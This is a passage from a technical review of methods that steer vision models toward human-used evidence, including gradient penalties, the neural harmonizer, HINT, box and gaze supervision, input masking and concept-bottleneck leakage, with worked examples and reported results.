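Ordinary training runs a forward pass to get the output, then a backward pass to find how each parameter affects the loss. With a gradient penalty, the loss also contains a derivative, the input gradient. The software runs a forward pass, runs a backward pass to get the input gradient, computes the penalty, and then differentiates through both passes to find how each parameter affects that gradient. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep.

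Two methods can reduce this computation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) replaces the derivative of the gradient with a finite difference. The method finds the gradient's direction, takes a short step that way and measures how much the loss changes. This needs only two ordinary backward passes and was considerably more efficient on large networks. It penalises the whole gradient, but stepping only along the marked inputs should adapt it to human annotations. The second method computes the attribution map at a late layer, so the extra passes cover only the last part of the network.

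### Gradients that are small only at the training images

A penalty on the gradient at each training image controls the network's behaviour only very close to those images. In the two-input example, suppose a more flexible model replaces the marker's contribution $2x_2$ with $2h(x_2)$, where

$$h(x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(3x_2 - x_2^3)$$

This curve equals 1 at $x_2 = 1$ and $-1$ at $x_2 = -1$, but it is flat at both points. The new model gives the same answers as the marker model for both marker styles, so it still misses the disease when the marker is reversed. But its penalty is zero, so it beats the lesion model at every value of $\lambda_1$.

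Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that real networks have a similar problem, because imperceptible changes to an image can drastically change its gradient. They penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image instead of the gradient at the image itself:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x + m\odot\xi) \big\|$$

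The mask $m$ is 1 on irrelevant inputs and 0 on relevant ones, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The perturbation $\xi$ therefore changes only the irrelevant inputs, by less than $\epsilon$ in total. If the gradient on those inputs stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, such a change can move the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. In the example, the logit has a slope of 2.25 at $x_2 = 0.5$, so a search that reached that far would detect the marker's effect. The search would need a radius of 2 to cover the full swap from 1 to $-1$.

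Finding the true maximum is intractable for deep networks, so Ghitu and colleagues test three approximations. The random version samples perturbations and takes the worst one, and the adversarial version follows gradients towards a bad perturbation. Both can miss the true maximum. The certified version tracks the range of values each layer could take over the whole neighbourhood. This gives an upper limit that is always higher than the true maximum.

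Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any subgroup of images. The worst subgroup is usually one where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The best earlier method in the comparison limits how much the output can change when irrelevant inputs change, and combines this with the gradient penalty from 2017.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Best earlier method | Best robust version |
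| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% (certified) |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% (random) |
| Photographs of plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% (certified) |

Results on the photographs varied a lot between training runs. On the plants, for example, the simple gradient penalty had a standard deviation of about 21 points. The best version also differs between datasets. The random version did best on the skin lesions, but on the plants it was less accurate than the best earlier method. The certified version has results for only four of the six datasets, and ImageNet is not one of them. On the ImageNet photographs, the adversarial version kept the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training and made the model more sensitive to the relevant parts of the image relative to the rest.

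People still have to supply masks of the irrelevant regions, but masks for 20% of the training examples were enough to reduce reliance on the shortcuts. The certified version's worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST hardly changed as the researchers removed masks, until none were left.

### The neural harmonizer

Marking irrelevant regions works when someone knows what the shortcut is. In ordinary photographs there may be thousands of shortcuts, and it is easier to record what people do use. The ClickMe maps do this, but they are harder to put into a loss than a yes-or-no mask. Clicks and gradients have no common unit, and a click shows only roughly which pixels mattered. The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues deals with both problems. For a training image $x$ with a ClickMe map $\phi$, it works as follows:

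1. Compute the input gradient $g = \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, which serves as the network's attribution map.
2. Build a Gaussian pyramid of each map by blurring and shrinking it repeatedly. This gives versions $P_1, \dots, P_N$, from fine to coarse.
3. Standardise every version by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Keep only the positive part, which means setting every below-average value to zero.
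5. Measure the distance between the network's version and the human version at each level, and add up the distances.

Together with cross-entropy and weight decay, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \Big\|_2 \;+\; L_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta, x, y) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $z$ stands for standardising and the plus sign for keeping the positive part. The pyramid makes the loss tolerant of imprecise clicks. If the network's gradient peaks a few pixels away from the clicks on a dog's nose, the maps disagree at the finest level but agree at the coarser ones.

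Standardising puts both maps on the same scale. Suppose an image has four pixels, people clicked on them (0, 0, 0, 4) times, and the network's gradients are (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.005). Both maps become (0, 0, 0, 1.73) after steps 3 and 4, so the distance is zero. Because only the gradients' size relative to the rest of the image counts, nobody has to say how large they should be, which avoids one objection to rewarding gradients on relevant inputs.

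But the same steps can miss some reliance on irrelevant features. If the gradients were (0, 0, 1, 5), the third pixel would have a fifth of the influence of the fourth even though nobody clicked on it. Its value is below the average, so step 4 sets it to zero and the distance is only 0.03. The 2017 penalty would still increase the loss for that gradient if an annotator had marked the pixel as irrelevant.

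Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on all of ImageNet, using only cross-entropy and weight decay for images without a ClickMe map. Training took about a day on eight cores of Google's specialised chips. They measured agreement with people on separate images. The vision transformer's (ViT's) agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the noise ceiling, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about four percentage points. With the less noisy ceiling of 0.89 instead of 0.66, its agreement rises from about 21% to 54%. Two older convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved similarly. EfficientNetB0 also agreed much better with people but gained almost nothing in accuracy.

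Harmonized networks also matched the Clicktionary maps better, and they came closer to people in the timed task of spotting animals from a few visible features. The loss had not trained them for that task, so this result is better evidence about their features than the ClickMe score, which uses the same kind of gradient map as the loss.

A second kind of map, attention rollout, hardly changed. It combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers to trace which parts of the image feed into the output. Its correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 in the ordinary ViT and 0.38 in the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how the network turns visual information into a decision, not how it allocates attention. That fits the result on the timed task, but a developer who checked only attention rollout would have found no improvement.

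The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the harmonizer. The researchers used their own training recipe and checked that, without the harmonizer, it reproduced published results for ResNet50 and VGG16. They report no such check for the ViT, which gained the most accuracy with the harmonizer, so part of its four-point gain may come from the recipe. They did not harmonize very large models such as CLIP, because of the cost of training them, and say that these might need more human maps than ClickMe provides.

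### Matching the order of importance

Few tasks have human maps on the scale of ClickMe, so it matters how many a method needs. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps for only about 6% of its training data. The task was visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about a picture. The network can learn shortcuts from the question alone, such as answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas without using the picture. The human maps came from an earlier study in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question.

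The network works with regions of the picture that an object detector proposes. A region's human importance depends on how strongly the map marks the inside of the region compared with the outside. Its importance to the network is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features. HINT then compares every pair of regions. A pair adds nothing to the loss if people and the network rank it in the same order; otherwise, it adds the gap between the network's two values. Suppose people rate the bananas at 0.9 and a shelf at 0.2, while the network's values are 0.1 and 0.5. The orders differ, so the pair adds 0.4. As in the harmonizer, the human and network values don't need a common unit, because only the order of the human values matters.

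Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on VQA-CP, a dataset where the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, and human maps for only 1.5% of the data still raised it by about five points. On the standard version of the dataset, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.9% to 63.4%. Training the network's attention weights to match the same maps did not help on VQA-CP (39.4%). The researchers' explanation is that the network could attend to the right region without using it to answer. When they removed regions one at a time, the resulting changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

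The gain is less convincing because it came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. Accuracy rose by only three points on open questions, such as those about colour, and fell by about one point on questions about numbers. The rank correlation with human maps also remained low, rising only from −0.09 to 0.18. Something other than the human maps may have raised the accuracy. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) supports this, reporting that HINT scored 48.2% with human maps, 48.0% with maps of irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones.

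The researchers also applied HINT to image captioning. The caption scores barely changed, but people who compared the two models' attribution maps judged the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the ordinary one in 33.1%. This gain in plausibility could persuade users to trust a model that performs no better.

### Guidance from boxes

A rectangle around an object takes much less work to draw than an exact outline, and many datasets already include such boxes. But a box around a bird also contains background, such as branches and sky. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares how well four losses work on everyday photographs when the boxes include background.

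| Loss | Effect inside the box | Effect outside the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 distance | pushes every pixel towards full importance | pushes importance towards zero |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | pushes every pixel towards full importance | none |
| Generalised 2017 penalty | none | pushes importance towards zero |
| Energy | raises the share of importance that falls here | lowers the share that falls here |

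The Energy loss, which they propose, is the negative of

$$\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A^+$ is the positive part of the attribution map. In other words, training increases the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. It does not matter how the attribution is spread within the box, so the network is free to ignore the branches.

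The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between this share and classification performance, while the L1 loss gave the best overlap between map and box. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so these results alone don't show which is better. Two other findings favour the Energy loss more clearly. Within the box, its maps concentrated on the object itself. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% also barely changed its results but markedly worsened those of the L1 loss.

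Boxes on only 25 images, 1% of one dataset's training images, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. Classification performance fell by 0.3 points on the F1 score, which rewards a model for finding the objects that are present without reporting others. Boxes on 10% of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them. Computing the attribution map at an intermediate layer made training up to twice as fast and still improved the detailed maps at the input.

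In general, though, performance fell as the maps became more concentrated on the objects. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. Background that helps identify an object in training also helps in testing, so a network that stops using it loses useful evidence.

The researchers tested the method under distribution shift on Waterbirds-100. In its training images, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water, but in the test images both kinds are equally likely to appear on either background. With boxes on 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss, though even 56.1% is poor for a choice between two answers. The researchers then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background, and guided it towards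 everything outside the box. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, so the boxes do not help merely by drawing networks towards objects.

One chest X-ray can show several abnormalities in different places, so Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, compute a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality present and compare it only with the boxes that radiologists drew for that abnormality. Their loss is the share of the map's strongest values that fall outside those boxes. They tested it on four networks and 15,000 X-rays with boxes for 14 abnormalities. The share of attribution inside the right boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625 in EfficientNet-B1 and from 0.05–0.10 to 0.40–0.57 in the three transformers. Most of the increase came with the smallest loss weight they tried, 0.1.

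The diagnoses changed little. At the largest weight, the F1 score rose from 0.690 to 0.692 in EfficientNet-B1. It also rose in two of the three transformers and fell in the third, but the researchers trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be chance. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), also found more concentrated maps with about the same validation accuracy. Neither result shows whether the network has stopped using a shortcut. The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training ones, and Grad-CAM supplied both the training signal and the score. Faruqui and Dubey say that their results do not establish causal faithfulness.

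Their method also differs between the networks. Grad-CAM's channel weights are themselves gradients, so training through them requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute. The researchers kept these for EfficientNet-B1 but treated the weights as constants for the transformers. The loss can then still change where in the image each channel responds, but it provides no direct signal about how the later layers use the channels. A transformer's map could therefore improve without any change in how those layers reach the decision, and only tests that change the images could rule this out.

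### Training without human annotation

Some methods try to work without human annotations. Ross and colleagues suggested training a series of networks on the same data, each with a penalty on the inputs where the earlier ones had their largest gradients, so that each network has to find a new way to reach the right answers. On Decoy MNIST, the first network used the grey squares, and the second classified the test digits as well as a network trained without squares. An expert still has to choose the network with sensible features, but that takes far less work than annotating thousands of images.

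ALIGN, which Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, propose, leaves out the expert too. It trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. For each image the masker produces a mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1. Its main goal is to bring the following difference as close to 1 as possible:

$$f_y\big(x\odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x\odot (1-M(x))\big)$$

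Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The mask should therefore keep enough of the image for the classifier to answer correctly, and the removed parts alone should not be enough. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier minimizes cross-entropy, the mismatch between its Grad-CAM map and the mask, and a term that makes its maps consistent when two images are blended. The two networks train alternately after a warm-up in which only the classifier trains.

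Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections with the same five categories. They trained on one collection and tested on the others. ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairings. When trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, it reached 96.6%, against 91.9% for the next best method and 90.0% for ordinary training. But when trained on SUN09, it reached only 65.8% on Caltech101, against 83.2% for the best method and 73.4% for ordinary training.

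They also replaced the learned masks with ones from the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects. On all four collections, classifiers with these masks were 0.1 to 2.7 points less accurate than classifiers without mask guidance when tested on the same collection they had trained on. The tool does not identify which object the label refers to, and for some pictures of dogs it outlined mostly the surroundings.

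ALIGN has a more basic problem as a way to teach models human features, because its training uses no information about which features people use. The masker learns from the classifier which parts of the image are enough for the right answer. Suppose the classifier identifies COVID-19 from the laterality marker. A mask that keeps only the marker would then meet the masker's goal very well. The classifier would be confident with the marker and unsure without it, and the mask would be small and smooth. The explanation loss would then reinforce the classifier's reliance on the marker. In the VLCS photographs, the object is usually the best evidence, which may be why the masks often cover it. On X-rays from two hospitals, a person would still have to specify that the marker is irrelevant.

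## How else can training steer a model toward human evidence?

Training can also use the human guidance from an explanation loss to shape the network's attention weights, change the images it learns from, or make an intermediate layer predict concepts people have named.

### Matching attention weights to gaze

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. From these lists, an attention layer computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each patch, and a query $q$ to compare with the keys. The closer a patch's key is to the query, the larger its attention weight:

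$$A_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i A_i\,v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Attention supervision trains these weights to match where people look or what they mark.

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, did this for models that describe first-person video in words. A gaze recording is a series of points, so they blurred each point into a small spot and added up the spots from a short window, for example 200 milliseconds, about the length of a fixation. They shifted earlier spots to follow the motion in the video and left out points on things that had gone out of view. The sum of the resulting map within each patch, divided by the total, gives a human distribution $H$ over the same patches as $A$. The loss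 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(A\,\|\,H) = \sum_i A_i \ln\frac{A_i}{H_i}$$

Suppose an X-ray has only three patches: a clouded part of the lung, the rest of the lung and the laterality marker. Radiologists divide their gaze among them in the proportions $H = (0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$, while the network's attention is $A = (0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6)$. The three terms are then $-0.220$, $-0.081$ and $1.075$, so the loss is 0.774, and the only positive term comes from the marker. If training moves the attention to $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$, the loss falls to about 0.05.

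The order of $A$ and $H$ matters. If the network attended only to the clouded patch, this loss would be 0.51, but $D_{\text{KL}}(H\,\|\,A)$ would be infinite because people also looked at other patches. Pani and Yang's loss therefore mainly penalises attention to places where people seldom looked, and only lightly penalises a focus narrower than people's.

Their training raised the share of the ten most attended patches that fell within people's gaze from 42% to 68%. With OpenFlamingo, one of five models they tried, the similarity between predicted and reference descriptions of the next two seconds rose from 0.65 to 0.75. Adding the new attention block without the gaze loss gave 0.63, so the block doesn't explain the gain. Making the gaze loss ten times stronger lowered the similarity slightly, to 0.74, perhaps because it kept the model from using relevant things that people had not looked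 at. But they ran no control with mismatched gaze, so part of the gain could come from concentrating attention, regardless of where. Researchers also use human gaze to train driving systems and robots.

An attention weight doesn't measure how much a patch contributes to the decision, because the contribution also depends on the patch's value. In the X-ray example, suppose each value is a single number that adds to the score for disease, with values of 0.1, 0.1 and, for the marker, 5. Before training, the score is 3.04. With the more human-like attention, it falls to 1.08, but the marker still supplies 1.00 of that. The network could roughly restore the original score by tripling the marker's value, without changing its attention. Attention is even harder to interpret in later layers, where a patch's list of numbers already includes information from other patches.

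This may be why Selvaraju and colleagues gained nothing from attention supervision in visual question answering. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) also tried it for that task in *VisFIS* and dropped it after early experiments suggested it was not effective.

### How closely should a model follow gaze?

People look at some places only to check them again or refresh their memory, so a model may not benefit from copying every fixation. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues tested this in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), using 7,109 gaze recordings of people reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. A large model wrote out reasoning for each picture, with an image location for every step, and a smaller model learned to produce such reasoning, without supervision of its attention weights. The versions of this training differed in how the large model had to use the recorded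 gaze.

| Use of gaze in the training examples | Accuracy | Match with gaze (bits per fixation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, but from another picture | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| A selection of the fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as suggestions, other places allowed | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how much better the model's locations predicted people's fixations than a uniform guess did. One half of people's fixations predicted the other half at 1.97 bits. The version that matched gaze most closely was more than eight points less accurate than the version without gaze. It was also no more accurate than the version with gaze from the wrong pictures, so a step for every fixation seems to reduce accuracy whether or not the fixations are relevant.

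Treating gaze as suggestions gave the best accuracy, but after a further round of training that rewarded correct answers, this model and the one without gaze both reached 68.8%. The gaze-guided model still pointed at or near the thing it was describing more often, in 84.1% of cases compared with 79.8% for the model without gaze.

### Retuning a vision transformer on fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, asked whether a trained classifier could acquire human attention patterns without losing accuracy. The classifier was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google trained on ImageNet. Knights updated only its self-attention weights, about a third of its parameters. The human attention maps came from SALICON, a set of 15,000 photographs with fixation data estimated from mouse movements instead of eye tracking. A control network had the same training, except that each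 photograph was paired with another photograph's map.

The loss had two equally weighted terms:

$$L = \big\| s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{old}}(x) \big\|^2 + D_{\text{KL}}$$

The KL term compares the human map with the network's attention rollout. The other term compares $s$, the internal state that the last layer uses to predict the category, before and after tuning (the paper averages the squared differences).

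The tuned network matched the human maps better than both the original and the control on all five measures, and its match improved on every test photograph. The original had given slightly more attention per pixel to large objects than to small ones. After tuning, the network gave more to small ones, as people do. Other changes were small. People's maps are more concentrated than the network's, and tuning closed about a tenth of that gap. People also favour animals and other people over inanimate things, with a measured preference of 0.077. The network's preference rose from 0.021 to 0.029 after tuning, but the control reached 0.025, so tuning on the wrong maps produced half of this gain.

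Accuracy did not change on ImageNet, on distorted images or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The first term of the loss penalised any change in the state that determines the answer, and the layer that reads that state was frozen, so training held the network's decisions in place while its attention changed. The result shows that a network can keep its accuracy while its attention maps become more human, but not that it now bases its decisions on more human features. To remove a shortcut, a developer would have to let the decisions change.

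Knights then applied an equivalent procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that a transformer has separate attention weights to adjust, whereas a convolutional network cannot redirect its focus without damaging its features. This may be right, but the ResNet run also used Grad-CAM instead of attention rollout, retrained a whole block of layers and had a different loss weight. The training itself may also have gone wrong, since it reduced the agreement that the loss was meant to increase. Fel and colleagues' harmonizer improved both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so convolutional networks can learn from human maps.

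### Better maps, similar accuracy

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also call their method attention supervision, but the "attention" is a Grad-CAM map, so the method is strictly an explanation loss. Their guidance is an exact outline of the object. They add $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the task loss, where $\alpha$ is the map's average value inside the outline and $\beta$ is its average value outside. Because $\alpha$ averages over the whole object, the loss favours maps that cover all of it rather than one informative part.

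They trained six networks on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers. The figures for their vision transformer show how loosely the two kinds of improvement are connected:

| Images | Overlap of map and object, ordinary → CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary → CAMAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast ultrasound | 4.2% → 44.0% | 70.3% → 82.3% |
| Pets | 7.9% → 79.9% | 86.6% → 84.0% |
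| Flowers | 5.6% → 80.8% | 88.6% → 93.8% |

CAMAL raised accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of about two points. However, a version guided by maps from CLIP instead of outlines was more accurate than CAMAL about as often as it was less accurate, even though its maps overlapped the objects by no more than 12.5%. Much of the gain therefore probably doesn't come from matching the object better.

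The maps became somewhat more faithful. Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels in the order of importance given by each map. Confidence fell faster with CAMAL than with ordinary training, and the area under the confidence curve was 13.6% smaller. This suggests that the highlighted pixels matter to the network, although blacking out pixels also produces images unlike those it was trained on.

They also applied the loss to networks that learned to play four scenarios of the video game Doom by trial and error. The maps again improved clearly, but the increase in game score was not statistically significant. These maps explained the network's estimate of future reward, not its choice of action, so the loss affected how it played only indirectly.

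Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, found a similar split in factory inspection. They trained four convolutional networks to recognise defective bottles while matching the average activity of a late layer to outlines of the defects. This activity located defects significantly better in four of eight settings, but classification did not change significantly in any. The matching had no effect on ConvNeXt-T, apparently because averaging the activity of its last convolutional layer gives a map with little spatial information. The evidence is thin, since the whole dataset has only 63 real defective bottles. Still, a ResNet50's maps improved, which is another reason to doubt that Knights's failure reflects a general limit of such networks.

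### Hiding the parts people did not use

Input masking puts the human guidance into the images. Let $e$ be 1 on the pixels that people marked as relevant and 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be a filler such as plain grey. From each training image we can then make two more:

$$x_{\text{keep}} = e\odot x + (1-e)\odot b, \qquad x_{\text{remove}} = (1-e)\odot x + e\odot b$$

The network should give the right answer for $x_{\text{keep}}$, which contains only the marked region. For $x_{\text{remove}}$, which lacks that region, it should be unsure. Ying and colleagues train for both by adding two terms to the task loss:

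$$\mu_1\,\ell\big(f(x_{\text{keep}}),\,y\big) + \mu_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, f(x_{\text{remove}})\big)$$

where $U$ gives every category the same probability. The marked region can come from an outline, a box or, in some medical studies, radiologists' gaze.

Masking removes the marker from some images, so the network must make its predictions for them from what remains. An explanation loss instead leaves the marker in every image and penalises its apparent influence. Because masking doesn't use attribution maps during training, a misleading map cannot weaken its effect.

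The earlier X-ray model with two inputs shows why both terms are useful, again for the patient with a faint lesion ($x_1 = 0.2$) and the typical marker ($x_2 = 1$). Covering an input sets it to 0. Compare a model that uses both inputs with one that uses only the lesion:

| Training image | Loss with weights (2, 2) | Loss with weights (2, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.087 | 0.513 |
| Marker covered | 0.513 | 0.513 |
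| Lesion covered, target 50% | 0.434 | 0 |
| Marker style chosen at random | 0.935 | 0.513 |

Covering the marker encourages a model to learn from the lesion, but a model that uses only the lesion and one that also uses the marker do equally well on that image. If the original images stay in the training set, the model that also uses the marker still has the lower total loss. Covering the lesion and adding a loss term that rewards uncertainty can reverse this, because a model that ignores the marker is then unsure. In this example, the lesion-only model has the lower total loss once that term has a weight of about 1.

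A developer could instead train only on images with everything but the object removed. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that the deployed system would then need a reliable way to find the object, which adds computation to every prediction. It recommends cutting out the objects and pasting them onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. The last row of the table shows the effect of such swapping. A model that relies on the marker does badly on average because the marker now indicates the wrong answer half the time. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) distinguishes masking the image from masking a network's internal features at background positions. When only the internal features are masked, those at the object's position may already contain information from its surroundings.

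In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) tested several versions on ImageNet-9, a dataset of photographs in nine broad categories. In the hardest test, every object appeared on a background from a different category.

| Training | Ordinary test images | Misleading backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 47.5% |
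| Gradient penalty outside the object | 82.5% | 48.5% |
| Object removed, hole filled by an image generator | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5% | 53.3% |
| All three changes together | 81.9% | 55.5% |

A much stronger gradient penalty concentrated the maps on the objects about as well as shuffling the background did, but accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds fell to 45.9%. Changing the training data therefore helped accuracy on these images more than changing the maps did. Even the best version got nearly half of them wrong.

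How the object is removed matters a great deal. A hole in the shape of a cat still shows that there was a cat, so Chang and colleagues cut out rectangles. Filling the hole with repeated tiles of background reduced accuracy on misleading backgrounds to 45.9%, lower than with ordinary training. They also found that, on images without the object, training the network to give every category equal probability worked poorly, and penalising only the probability of the original category worked better. This penalty would be risky with only two categories, because on an X-ray with the lesion covered, it would reward the network for treating the marker as a sign of health.

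Ying and colleagues report that their method improved answers to questions about pictures by up to 4.7 points on test data with a different mix of answers than the training data. Random regions did not produce this improvement, unlike in the earlier results with HINT. But the method combines both masking terms with two terms that act on attribution maps, so the improvement may not come from masking alone.

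Masking works best when the shortcut and the evidence are in different places. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every image slightly brighter. The lung is still brighter after masking, so a model can still identify the hospital from the remaining pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues compare masking with explanation losses on planted shortcuts, and make the same point about a colour cast over the whole picture. Training for low confidence on $x_{\text{remove}}$ may help a little, because the cast is still visible there and the model is trained not to answer confidently from it. But a flexible network could meet that objective and still use the colour when an object is present. Randomly changing the brightness or colour of training images would address the problem more directly, but someone has to suspect the cue first.

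### Predicting named concepts before the label

Outlines and gaze show only where the evidence is, not which of its properties count. A concept bottleneck asks for the properties themselves. People choose a list of concepts, such as "clouding" and "fluid" for a chest X-ray, and label each training image with them. One part of the model, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image, and another part, $h$, predicts the label from those predictions alone:

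$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c)$$

Training usually combines the loss on the label with a loss on each concept.

A person can inspect and correct the concept scores. Suppose the model computes its raw score for pneumonia as $z = 4\hat c_1 + 2\hat c_2 - 3$, where $\hat c_1$ is the score for clouding and $\hat c_2$ the score for fluid. With scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the probability of pneumonia is 31%. If a radiologist sees definite clouding and sets the first score to 1, the probability becomes 88%. Editing an attribution map, by contrast, does not change the prediction.

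The arrangement works as intended only if the scores contain nothing but the concepts. Suppose two patients both have clouding, and the model scores the one with the typical marker 0.95 and the other 0.85. Both scores correctly round to 1, but $h$ can learn to treat the gap as evidence of disease. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage also undermines correction, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. A radiologist who changes 0.85 to 1 to confirm the clouding may unknowingly also signal to $h$ that the typical marker is present.

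The usual measure is concept-task leakage, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines for concept $i$ as

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat c_i) - R(c_i)\big), \qquad R(u) = \frac{I(u;\,y)}{H(y)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the true concept, $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label, so $R(u)$ is the share of that uncertainty that $u$ removes. For example, suppose half of all patients have pneumonia, so that $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If 80% of them have clouding and 20% of the other patients do, the true concept provides 0.28 bits about the label. If the decimals of the clouding score fully revealed the label, the score would provide 1 bit, and the leakage would be 0.72. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, does the same for the information that two concept scores share.

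*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage for four designs, each from a single training run. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score reached 0.098, and one that predicts a range of possible values for each concept reached 0.108. The fourth, an energy-based design, scored 0.002, but this is misleading because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The measure is calculated only from the concept scores, so it misses information that bypasses them.

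Another way to find hidden information is to train a simple classifier on each part of the model and see how well it predicts the label. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), classifiers tested on a standard set of bird photographs predicted the species better from the lists of numbers inside one model than from its visible concept scores. The difference was 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in a harder one. Someone who inspected only the scores would miss this extra information.

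*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that measure only accuracy. One retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or its category. If the model still classifies well, the information must be getting through some other way. The other test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. True concepts should help, so a drop in accuracy suggests that $h$ was relying on something extra in the scores. The paper's own model, which accounts for how concepts depend on each other, passed both tests. A "label-free" model, which needs no human concept labels for its images, leaked strongly.

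The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before $h$ receives it, which would make the inputs for the two patients with clouding in the example identical. Another is to add a training term that limits how much information the concept layer can hold beyond the concepts. Both can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. For instance, $h$ will receive the same input for two bird species that share every listed feature. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), forcing some models to use the bottleneck alone can make them substantially worse at the task. A longer list of concepts would help, but people would have to label the added concepts.

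Even without leakage, a bottleneck limits only what reaches $h$. The same paper cites evidence that a model can predict concepts accurately without relying only on features specific to those concepts. If most X-rays with clouding come from one hospital, $g$ can predict "clouding" from the hospital's marker. The score would be labeled "clouding" and would often be correct, but it would fail at another hospital just as an ordinary classifier does.

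## Can human choices and similarity judgements teach a model human features?

A concept bottleneck learns only the concepts that someone thought to list. People's choices can also reveal features they would struggle to name. Someone who groups a fox with a cat rather than with a starfish has used something that foxes and cats share, whether or not they could name it. Researchers have collected millions of such choices and trained models to reproduce them.

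### From similarities to a choice

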